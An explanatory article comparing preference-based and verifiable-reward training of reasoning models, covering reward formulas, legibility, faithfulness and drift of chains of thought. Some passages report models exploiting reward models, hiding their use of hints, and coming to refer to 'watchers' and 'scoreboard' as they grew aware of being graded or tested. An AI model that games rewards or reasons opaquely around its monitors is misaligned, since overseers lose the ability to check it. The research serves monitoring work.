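# Clear Explanations and Correct Answers in Reasoning Models: Training on Human Preferences and Training on Verifiable Rewards

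## The two kinds of training, and what clear and correct mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish. An ordinary chat model starts on the poem, while R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first writes several paragraphs about imagery, rhythm and length. On a hard mathematics problem, the working can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and R1 in January 2025 were the first successes of this kind, and most of the industry soon adopted the same style of training.

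Developers first train a reasoning model to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, and then usually to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Reinforcement learning comes next, and here the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying text. It writes several attempts, something outside the model scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over the same questions. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT adjusts the model token by token, while reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

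Training makes whatever tends to accompany a high score more common. This includes useful habits, like rechecking a sum, and quirks of wording that happened to appear in high-scoring answers. What the model learns therefore depends a lot on where the scores come from.

### Scores from people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Nobody can pay raters to judge every attempt in a training run, so developers use the recorded choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual bridge between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

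$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, summed over all recorded pairs of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$.

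*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) analyses the idealised case in which the score is fitted to unlimited comparisons and can take any value. Ranking responses by score is then the same as ranking them by how often raters would prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count. A correct solution therefore scores well only to the extent that raters pick it.

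The language model then trains against this score. With the notation slightly adapted, Lambert, in *Training Overview*, gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two distributions have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for people, and a model that optimises hard against it will find texts that it overrates. (Halpern and colleagues write the same weight as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ is a loose leash in their survey and a tight one in Lambert's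 book.)

### Scores from a checker

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a program where the reward model was. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list the common kinds: unit tests for code, exact matching of numbers or strings for mathematics, and lookups that test a citation against its source. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set the two objectives side by side, and on paper the change is small:

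$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}\Big]$$

The known right answer is $y^*$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the model's answer $y$ matches it and 0 otherwise. The model writes its working, $z$, before $y$, so $z$ affects $y$, but $z$ does not appear in the reward. A right answer would still get a reward of 1 if the working were in fragments or mixed three languages.

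In Lambert's textbook examples, a reward model scoring an explanation of opportunity cost has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and combine them into one number. But a line of code can score an answer to the sum of the primes below 20. It extracts the boxed final number, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and compares it with 77.

The best-documented case is R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each update used 32 questions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward combined an accuracy score with a format score, which checked only that the model put its working between the right pair of markers. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models learn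 to exploit them during long training runs.

To turn rewards into updates DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If a group of $G$ attempts earns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of that attempt and a negative one lowers it, with a limit on how much a single batch can change it. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a muddled aside gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

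GRPO works with either kind of score, and most current models are trained on both. R1 went through SFT on selected reasoning samples, then RLVR, then SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and finally a stage that used checkers for reasoning problems and reward models for everything else. The practical question is therefore which reward applies to which piece of text, and how strongly.

### Four solutions to one problem

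To illustrate the difference, suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5. The correct answer is 47, and the model produces these four attempts.

- Clear and correct: there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. The 6 multiples of 15 appear in both counts, so subtract them once: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.
- Garbled and correct: "33 w/ 20, fifteen-ones six dup, wait no ok minus, 47."
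- Clear and wrong: there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. We want the numbers in either group, so we add them: 33 + 20 = 53.
- Garbled and wrong: "20 then 33, six both gone twice, 41."

A checker compares the last number with 47. A reward model's scores depend on the preferences of the raters it learned from. The scores below are made up to represent raters who like tidy prose and sometimes overlook a missing step.

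| Solution | Checker reward | Advantage | Reward-model score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 1 | +1 | 2.0 | +1.09 |
| Garbled, correct | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.22 |
| Clear, wrong | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | +0.65 |
| Garbled, wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.53 |

The checker rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct solutions get +1 and the incorrect ones get −1. (This standard deviation divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size would give ±0.87, with the same signs.) The two correct solutions get the same push, however clear each one is. If all four attempts had been correct, every reward would equal the mean and there would be no push, even if two of them were badly written.

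The reward-model scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.15. With these scores, training reinforces the fluent wrong solution and discourages the garbled correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores imply that the raters would choose the fluent solution, which answers 53, over the garbled one, which answers 47, about 73% of the time.

The second result depends on the score raters give the clear wrong solution. If they noticed the double counting more often and that score dropped from 1.5 to 0, the mean would fall to 0.375. The garbled correct solution would then move to about +0.12 and the clear wrong one to about −0.35, so both would change sign. Whether preference training favours correctness over clarity therefore depends on how often people catch the mistake, which varies with the raters and the difficulty of the problem.

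The checker's indifference to clarity has an exact form too. Halpern and colleagues give the policy that would maximise the penalised objective if training worked perfectly. In Lambert's notation,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a 0/1 reward, ideal training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. If the starting model wrote three clear correct solutions for each garbled correct one, the ideal trained model would too. Real runs may not preserve that ratio. Tu and colleagues describe a KL penalty as typical of RLVR, but Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now turn it off. DeepSeek kept a very weak one, with a weight of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the starting model. Under those conditions, the ratio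 of clear to garbled solutions can drift, and the reward does not correct it.

Clarity can drift in either direction. Suppose four of eight attempts are clear and four are garbled, and three of the clear ones and one of the garbled ones are right. The advantages of the clear attempts add up to +2 and those of the garbled ones to −2, so training makes clear writing more likely as a side effect of rewarding right answers. If terse private shorthand produced more right answers, training would make shorthand more likely in the same way. The algebra doesn't determine which of these happens in practice.

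### The trace and the explanation

So far "solution" has covered two texts that a reasoning model keeps separate. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is what the model writes while working towards an answer. The explanation justifies the answer to a reader. Sometimes one text is both, as in a school-style worked solution. A model like R1 writes the trace first, between its markers, and then a shorter response for the user.

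The trace and the final answer can be rewarded differently. In R1's final training stage, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the closing summary, which DeepSeek chose in order to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward for harmlessness covered the trace as well. Bhaskar and colleagues had small models write a trace before answering everyday requests, and a preference-based reward model scored only the answer. So a model can also write a trace under RLHF, and the trace then goes unscored, just as it does when a checker grades the answer.

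A model's final response can be clear even when its trace is not, so someone who reads only the response can't tell what the trace looked like. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and the model QwQ often wrote traces full of nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, followed by perfectly coherent final responses. The size of the effect is in doubt, at least for R1. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the R1 experiment through a different hosting company, with an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. Some of the garbling may therefore have come from the way the original host served the model.

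### Legible, checkable, faithful

"Clear" hides a further three properties, and people who argue about clarity often have different ones in mind.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a text and spot its errors, so it always depends on who the reader is. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, for instance, is about whether a weaker model can follow a stronger one's trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade legibility from 0 to 4 by whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace. A confused or mistaken trace can still score 4. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer. When they removed steps from good traces, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed perfectly legible. A language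 model did the grading, so the scores are estimates of what a human could follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use a stricter standard, which requires the reader to understand the text well enough to catch any error in it.

Checkability is the testable version that Kirchner and colleagues propose, and it has two parts. Write $\pi(x)$ for the solution a model gives to problem $x$, and $v$ for the verdict of a judge, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Completeness requires that the model's solutions be correct and that the judge accept them:

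$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \quad\text{for every } x$$

Soundness requires that no model $\pi'$ of the same family, even one that is trying to mislead, can get a wrong solution past the judge:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$$

In the example above, a judge who rejects the garbled but correct solution, 47, violates completeness, and a judge who accepts the tidy but wrong one, 53, violates soundness. No real judge is perfectly complete or perfectly sound, so in experiments the researchers settle for high acceptance of correct solutions and few false acceptances under a limited set of attacks. Checkability is a property of a solver and a judge together, not of a single text.

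Faithfulness is how closely a text reflects the process that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Researchers instead cut the reasoning trace short, plant a mistake in it or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. They also put hints in questions and check whether the model follows them without mentioning them.

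In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of single steps by restarting a model many times from each point in a trace and counting how often it reached its original final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks read alike, but the first didn't change the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. A step with no measured effect may still contribute, since the model might have reached the same thought by another route. However, a reader can't pick out the decisive step from the wording, and language models asked to do so beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data would allow.

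Each property can hold without the other two:

- Legible only. A model takes its answer from a hint in the question and writes a smooth derivation that never mentions the hint. An expert can follow every line. A weaker judge accepts it, and would just as readily accept a smooth derivation of a wrong answer.
- Checkable only. Asked to factor 8,633, a model writes half a page of scrambled text that played no part in finding the factors, then "89 × 97". Nobody can follow the half page, but anyone who can multiply can accept the right factors and reject wrong ones.
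- Faithful only. A model works in a dense private code and truly depends on it, so that changing one line changes the answer. Human readers can't follow the code, and a weaker judge can't tell a sound derivation from a broken one.

These are extreme cases, and in ordinary training the properties may well improve together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for faithfulness alone also raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average. But a gain in one property is weak evidence of a gain in the others. Checkability usually matters most to a user deciding whether to trust an answer.

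### Where correctness is exact, and the five views

Chess and formal mathematics are good places to study this because programs can check answers there so well. A chess engine determines which move is best, and by how much, to the depth it has searched, but it doesn't show the plan or threat that would help a player understand the move. A proof checker verifies that each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of its logic, but it doesn't show which idea makes the proof work or whether the formal statement captures what its author meant.

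There are five competing views on how training should treat clarity. The first is that rewarding only correct answers makes reasoning harder to follow, and that making it checkable again sacrifices some accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. The second is that training on human preferences keeps explanations clear, though critics reply that raters end up rewarding persuasion. The third attributes unreadable reasoning mostly to the starting model and its data, not the reward. The fourth is that clarity and correctness should be trained together, for instance through a prover-verifier game, in which a small model learns to judge solutions while a larger one learns to write solutions that convince it. The fifth is that the model should be free to solve the problem in whatever form works best and write the explanation afterwards.

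## The view that rewarding only correct answers makes reasoning harder to follow

On the first of the five views, a checker's indifference to clarity is enough to spoil a model's writing over a long training run.

Reasoning can start to become harder to follow by chance. Suppose a model includes an irrelevant word, say "marinade", in 4 of its 16 attempts at a question. Eight of the 16 are right, and the word has no bearing on which. Under GRPO, a right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one gets −1, so the updates to the word's probability cancel when exactly two of the four attempts containing it are right. This happens by chance in 43% of such groups. In the other 57%, the word becomes slightly more or less common. Over many questions these changes mostly average out, but not entirely, and the remainder carries over into the next round of attempts.

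Training can also make a word more common because it appears alongside something that does help. If "marinade" tends to turn up in long attempts, and long attempts are right more often, training will make both the word and long attempts more common.

SFT would discourage the model from using "marinade" because the word isn't in the example texts. In RLVR, only the KL penalty discourages such wording, and many projects have weakened it or turned it off. Even with the penalty, training still favors a strange phrase if it raises accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty.

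### Drift as a theorem

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give this argument a mathematical form. They define a model's language drift as its average distance from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P^{HL}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for question $x$. Nobody can compute it, but the proofs only require that it exists. In this set-up, an RLVR run is any sequence of model versions whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run is any sequence whose fit to the example texts never gets worse.

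Under SFT, drift has an upper limit that depends on the starting model and on how far the examples are from human language. To prove that drift has no limit under RLVR, Sullivan and Koller mix the starting model with a hypothetical one that always gives the best answer, but only after the least human-like trace available. As the hypothetical model's share of the mixture increases, reward rises and drift grows without limit.

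So the reward does not limit drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this does not mean drift will happen, and they cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues arguing that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach. This result is weaker than the suggestion they draw from it, that nobody can make traces easier to monitor at the frontier without losing performance, because their measure of drift also counts the absence of human mistakes. Suppose people get a question right 60% of the time. When a model gets it right, it writes what the successful people write, in the same proportions, and on the rare occasions when it fails, it writes what the unsuccessful people write. Every trace is then ordinary human prose. Yet the model's drift is about 1.2 (using natural logarithms)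 if it fails 1% of the time, about 3.0 if it fails 0.01% of the time, and infinite if it never fails.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a task where people mostly fail, a model that kept writing human-style traces and then gave right answers would have changed what the words in those traces mean. That doesn't follow if a few people do write good solutions, since the model could learn to write like those few. They also have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also reports that rewarding only the answer is not enough to produce reasoning that an outside verifier can use. But adding a reward for the reasoning itself improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

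### The experiment on grade-school mathematics

Much of the support for this view comes from a 2024 experiment at OpenAI. Kirchner and colleagues were developing a way to keep solutions checkable and needed a baseline trained only for correctness. They started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematics, including human-written proofs and derivations. They then trained it on grade-school word problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. A program compared each final answer with the key, and a small KL penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point.

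Accuracy rose to a high level, and the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. At about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions were hitting the maximum length.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked contractors to judge solutions from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They drew up to one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each version, and left out problems where a version's samples were all right or all wrong. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers told them to forgive awkward language and to judge the mathematics of the whole solution, regardless of its final number. The full campaign, which also covered models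 trained to be checkable, used 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

The contractors could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct. They were noticeably slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions. According to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on the less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

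Some of the loss may come from the time limit. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read, and a contractor who runs out of time has to guess, even if every line is clear. The test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of garbled writing. The comparison between versions also isn't quite even, because a more accurate model tends to fail on harder problems, where mistakes may be harder to see.

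The problems were also easy and fairly uniform, and all came from one dataset, so they leave open what happens in harder mathematics. But their easiness also means that the contractors were struggling with arithmetic they could have done themselves.

A bigger limitation is that the model had no separate space for reasoning, so the text the contractors read was also its reasoning trace. Kirchner and colleagues say this may make their measured trade-off too pessimistic. They could also have stopped training the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate but more readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

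### The same problems, trained both ways

Sullivan and Koller compared the two kinds of training directly in a newer test. They took three small models with no prior instruction training and trained each on the same grade-school problems, using either SFT on written solutions or RLVR. They ran each combination five times, for 30 runs in all.

They measured legibility with other models as readers, much as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* does. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and showed the text before each cut to three small chat models, which had to guess the answer the trace was heading for. The readers never saw the question, so they had to rely on the trace. A reader scored a point if its guess matched the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, whether or not that answer was correct.

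| Starting model | Accuracy before | After SFT | After RLVR | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | Same, at matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The legibility figures are areas between the two curves of reader success, and a negative number means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow. (The untrained models often answered the question and then carried on inventing new ones, so "accuracy before" counts a right answer in either first or last place.)

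Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became less legible under RLVR than under SFT, but Qwen's did not. Sullivan and Koller explain the difference by what each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had to learn new methods for problems they could hardly solve before, and their use of language changed as they did so. If this explanation is right, legibility should decline most in frontier training, where developers use RLVR on tasks that models can't yet do.

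One model out of three is weak evidence for that explanation, since Qwen also differs from the others in size and training data. SFT is also a demanding baseline, because here it means imitating school-style worked solutions. A negative number means that RLVR traces are harder to follow than those imitations, but not necessarily that RLVR made a model less legible than it was at the start.

The drift was also mild. In one problem, a groomer charges 100 dollars, less a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama described the 100 dollars as the total cost of the dog, then gave the correct price for the grooming, 70 dollars. In another, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" but still reached the correct value, 23. A person can follow both, though the errors are somewhat irritating. Sullivan and Koller say that nothing in their experiments looks as bad as the worst traces from frontier models.

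### Odd words in the traces of large models

Those worst traces are very strange. Sullivan and Koller reproduce one from OpenAI's GPT-5, obtained by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and stray quotation marks where words should be, before moving on to the final steps of the code.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked some of this vocabulary through part of the reinforcement learning of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and they came to refer more often to something outside the task, such as whatever might be grading or monitoring the model. This kind of change is easy to miss because a sentence about a scoreboard seems readable to someone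 who takes the word in its usual sense. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but wrongly named other organisations, such as the safety group Redwood Research, as the source of the test. According to OpenAI, this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, has read many of these traces and described them in an August 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. According to Schoen, words like "illusions" and "marinade" were at first about as rare as in web text from 2017, then became far more common during capabilities training. In one trace, the model wrote that it needed to get marinade out of its brain. Such words were more frequent, per token of reasoning, on GPQA, a set of hard science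 questions, than on alignment tests. Schoen informally estimates that they make sense about a third of the time.

In the February 2026 system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a coding model, Apollo reports that 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The share rose 34-fold but was still only about one token in 180. Many of the foreign words were sensible substitutes for English ones. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages should count as drift, since bilingual people also do it.

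It's hard to say how much of a typical trace is illegible. *CLORE* (2026) averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a trace that is "illegible or task-irrelevant". Averaging reduces the effect of any single judge's bias, but the measure still combines garbled text with readable digressions. Some critics also suspect that the strangest traces get disproportionate attention.

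Users rarely see raw traces, but some have begun to complain about the text they do see. Sullivan and Koller describe tools that translate "Claudish", the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude models, into plain English. One example turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". Schoen mentions similar complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which tend to start using their own terminology on long tasks. These reports are anecdotal, but if the pattern is real, a separate final response doesn't fully protect the reader from unclear writing.

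### Shorthand, habit or noise

The drift argument explains why odd text would appear in a model's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether that text helps the model reach correct answers. If it does, forcing the model back to plain English will lower its accuracy; otherwise, accuracy might not change.

The odd words in these traces may be useful shorthand. Schoen compares the traces to notes on a phone, which make sense to their author but to few others. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text into a form that people can't read but a model can, with little loss. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* suggests that an odd word might switch a model into a certain mode of thinking, much as the commenter chants "math math math" before doing mathematics.

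Odd text might also help the model without meaning anything. A model does a certain amount of computation for every token, so even filler lets it compute more. In the other two explanations, the text is useless. It may be a habit that the model picked up by accident during training and that nothing in training discouraged. Or it may be noise, produced because the model has lost track of its reasoning or because someone is running it incorrectly.

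| Explanation | After deleting the odd text | After swapping in other filler | Where the odd text should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Where the same idea comes up |
| Room to compute | Accuracy falls | Accuracy mostly holds | Where a problem needs more work |
| Leftover habit | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Almost anywhere, in the same few words |
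| Noise | Accuracy holds or rises | Accuracy holds | Mostly in traces that have gone wrong |

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose removed the illegible portions of the models' reasoning, which lowered performance considerably, according to Sullivan and Koller. They conclude that the text was useful to the model and therefore legible to it. The result supports usefulness more strongly than legibility, because removing filler would also lower performance. Models are also not used to continuing from reasoning with gaps in it, so removing the same amount of plain English might do some harm too.

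Filler does help some models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 frontier models write irrelevant tokens on three artificial reasoning tasks. Many improved, by up to 13 percentage points, and the gain depended on which tokens they wrote. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning gave the model Qwen3-235B strong preferences for particular filler. This looks like the start of a habit, since the training produced no benefit from filler that lasted into testing.

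On some tasks, a trace cannot be all filler. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers tasks whose steps must be done in order, with no shortcut. It proves that replacing the trace with text written without looking at it lowers accuracy to the best a model could do without that reasoning, however the model was trained. The useful content could still be in a private code, and half the words could still be filler.

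Tests of individual steps give mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that 74–88% of steps were necessary to the answer in OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, compared with under 18% in general-purpose models. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, the figure for o4-mini was 24%. Since o4-mini learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the high figures count against the idea that such training fills traces with unnecessary steps. However, OpenAI doesn't normally show users the model's raw trace, so the steps tested were probably those in its visible answer.

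*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports an experiment that made words like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely during generation. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems hardly changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. These are ordinary English words, so the result shows that reasoning models use some words that add little to accuracy, but it doesn't show that "illusions" is one of them.

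Repetition is hard to reconcile with the shorthand explanation. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, another LessWrong post, quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and asks why an efficient code would repeat a word. Schoen notes that models also copy out whole questions they have already been given, which they would be unlikely to do if training were pushing them to be brief. In GPT-5.3-Codex, the foreign words appeared more often when the model was stuck in a loop, as the noise explanation predicts.

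Sullivan and Koller also had their trained models read each other's reasoning traces. RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models were worse than SFT-trained ones at following traces from other runs of the same training. Each run had apparently changed in its own way, which fits accidental habits well. It could also fit shorthand, since two people who invent abbreviations separately won't choose the same ones. But Schoen has seen "let's craft" persist through several generations of OpenAI models, and separate accidents would not produce that unless later models learned from the text of earlier ones.

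Different words may well have different explanations. OpenAI's metagaming study treats "watchers" and "scoreboard" as terms that increasingly refer to something, and places "disclaim" and "illusions" in reasoning that has broken down. Reading alone won't always distinguish the two groups, because Du and colleagues found that the wording of a step is a poor predictor of its effect. Schoen's team at first hoped to list what each term meant, but this was very difficult because the meanings changed so much with context.

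## The view that human preferences keep explanations clear, and the reply that they reward persuasion

Most people would choose a plain answer over an equally correct one containing "disclaim disclaim synergy", so a reward model trained on people's choices will tend to score clear text higher. This is the simplest argument for training on preferences.

Preference training also covers questions that have no answer key. No program can grade a meal plan, a letter of condolence or an account of why a theorem is interesting, but a person can say which of two versions is better. Supporters add that a model trained only on checkable tasks does worse in ordinary conversation.

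### Mathematics models in conversation

Bhaskar and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 7,500 real user requests, using a preference-based reward model to score the responses. They then compared these models with open models of similar size whose developers had concentrated on mathematics and similar subjects. On three chat benchmarks and one for creative writing, the preference-trained models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average.

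The reward alone doesn't explain that gap, because the mathematics models also learned from different data, and some of them learned by imitating a larger reasoning model.

A second comparison rules out the explanation that long reasoning itself makes a model worse at conversation. Each preference-trained model had a counterpart trained on the same requests with the same reward model, but the counterpart answered without first writing a reasoning trace. The instruction-tuned Llama's average chat score was 44.0 with a trace and 35.8 without. So the mathematics models probably fell behind because of what they were trained on or what the reward measured.

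### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated those two possibilities. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same optimiser on 5,000 prompts each, and varied only where the prompts and scores came from. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The score came either from a comparison with the known answer or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that scores the whole response without being given the right answer.

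| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier model | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

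MATH500 and AIME are mathematics tests scored by the percentage of correct answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks scored by how often a judge prefers the model's response to another model's.

RLVR on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score for conversation from 4.3 to 29.9 here, perhaps partly because an untrained model has to learn to answer the question and stop, as Qwen did in Sullivan and Koller's experiment. But preference training on chat requests raised the score about twice as much. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, trained with a verifier model on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3.

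Preference training also improved mathematics almost as much as training with the checker did. The share of MATH500 problems with a reasoning error fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after training on chat with the reward model, and to 19.6% after training on mathematics with the checker. This counts against the simple worry that training on raters' preferences improves style but makes answers less accurate. Training with the checker did better on AIME, where the problems are harder and mistakes might be harder for a reward model to detect. But when Yin and colleagues repeated the runs on an 8B model, the preference-trained version scored higher on AIME than the checker-trained one (15.7 against 13.5), so the difference may be noise.

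On mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. Preferences made a large difference only when the prompts allowed responses to differ in more than the final answer. A preference reward on mathematics therefore probably does little to teach a model to explain itself well in general, though the experiment didn't measure whether the mathematical solutions themselves became clearer.

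A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged both chat benchmarks. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The lead on Arena-Hard remained after an adjustment for length and formatting. But language-model judges and reward models may share the same weaknesses, such as favoring confident prose, and a second language-model judge wouldn't reveal them.

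The two rewards can also be used in sequence. A model trained first on mathematics with the checker and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, though it had twice as much training as the models in the table. DeepSeek used a broadly similar order for R1.

### When the rater can't check the answer

Critics of preference training argue that a rater who can't tell whether an answer is right can only reward answers that look right. A model can therefore learn to make its answers look right without getting better at the task.

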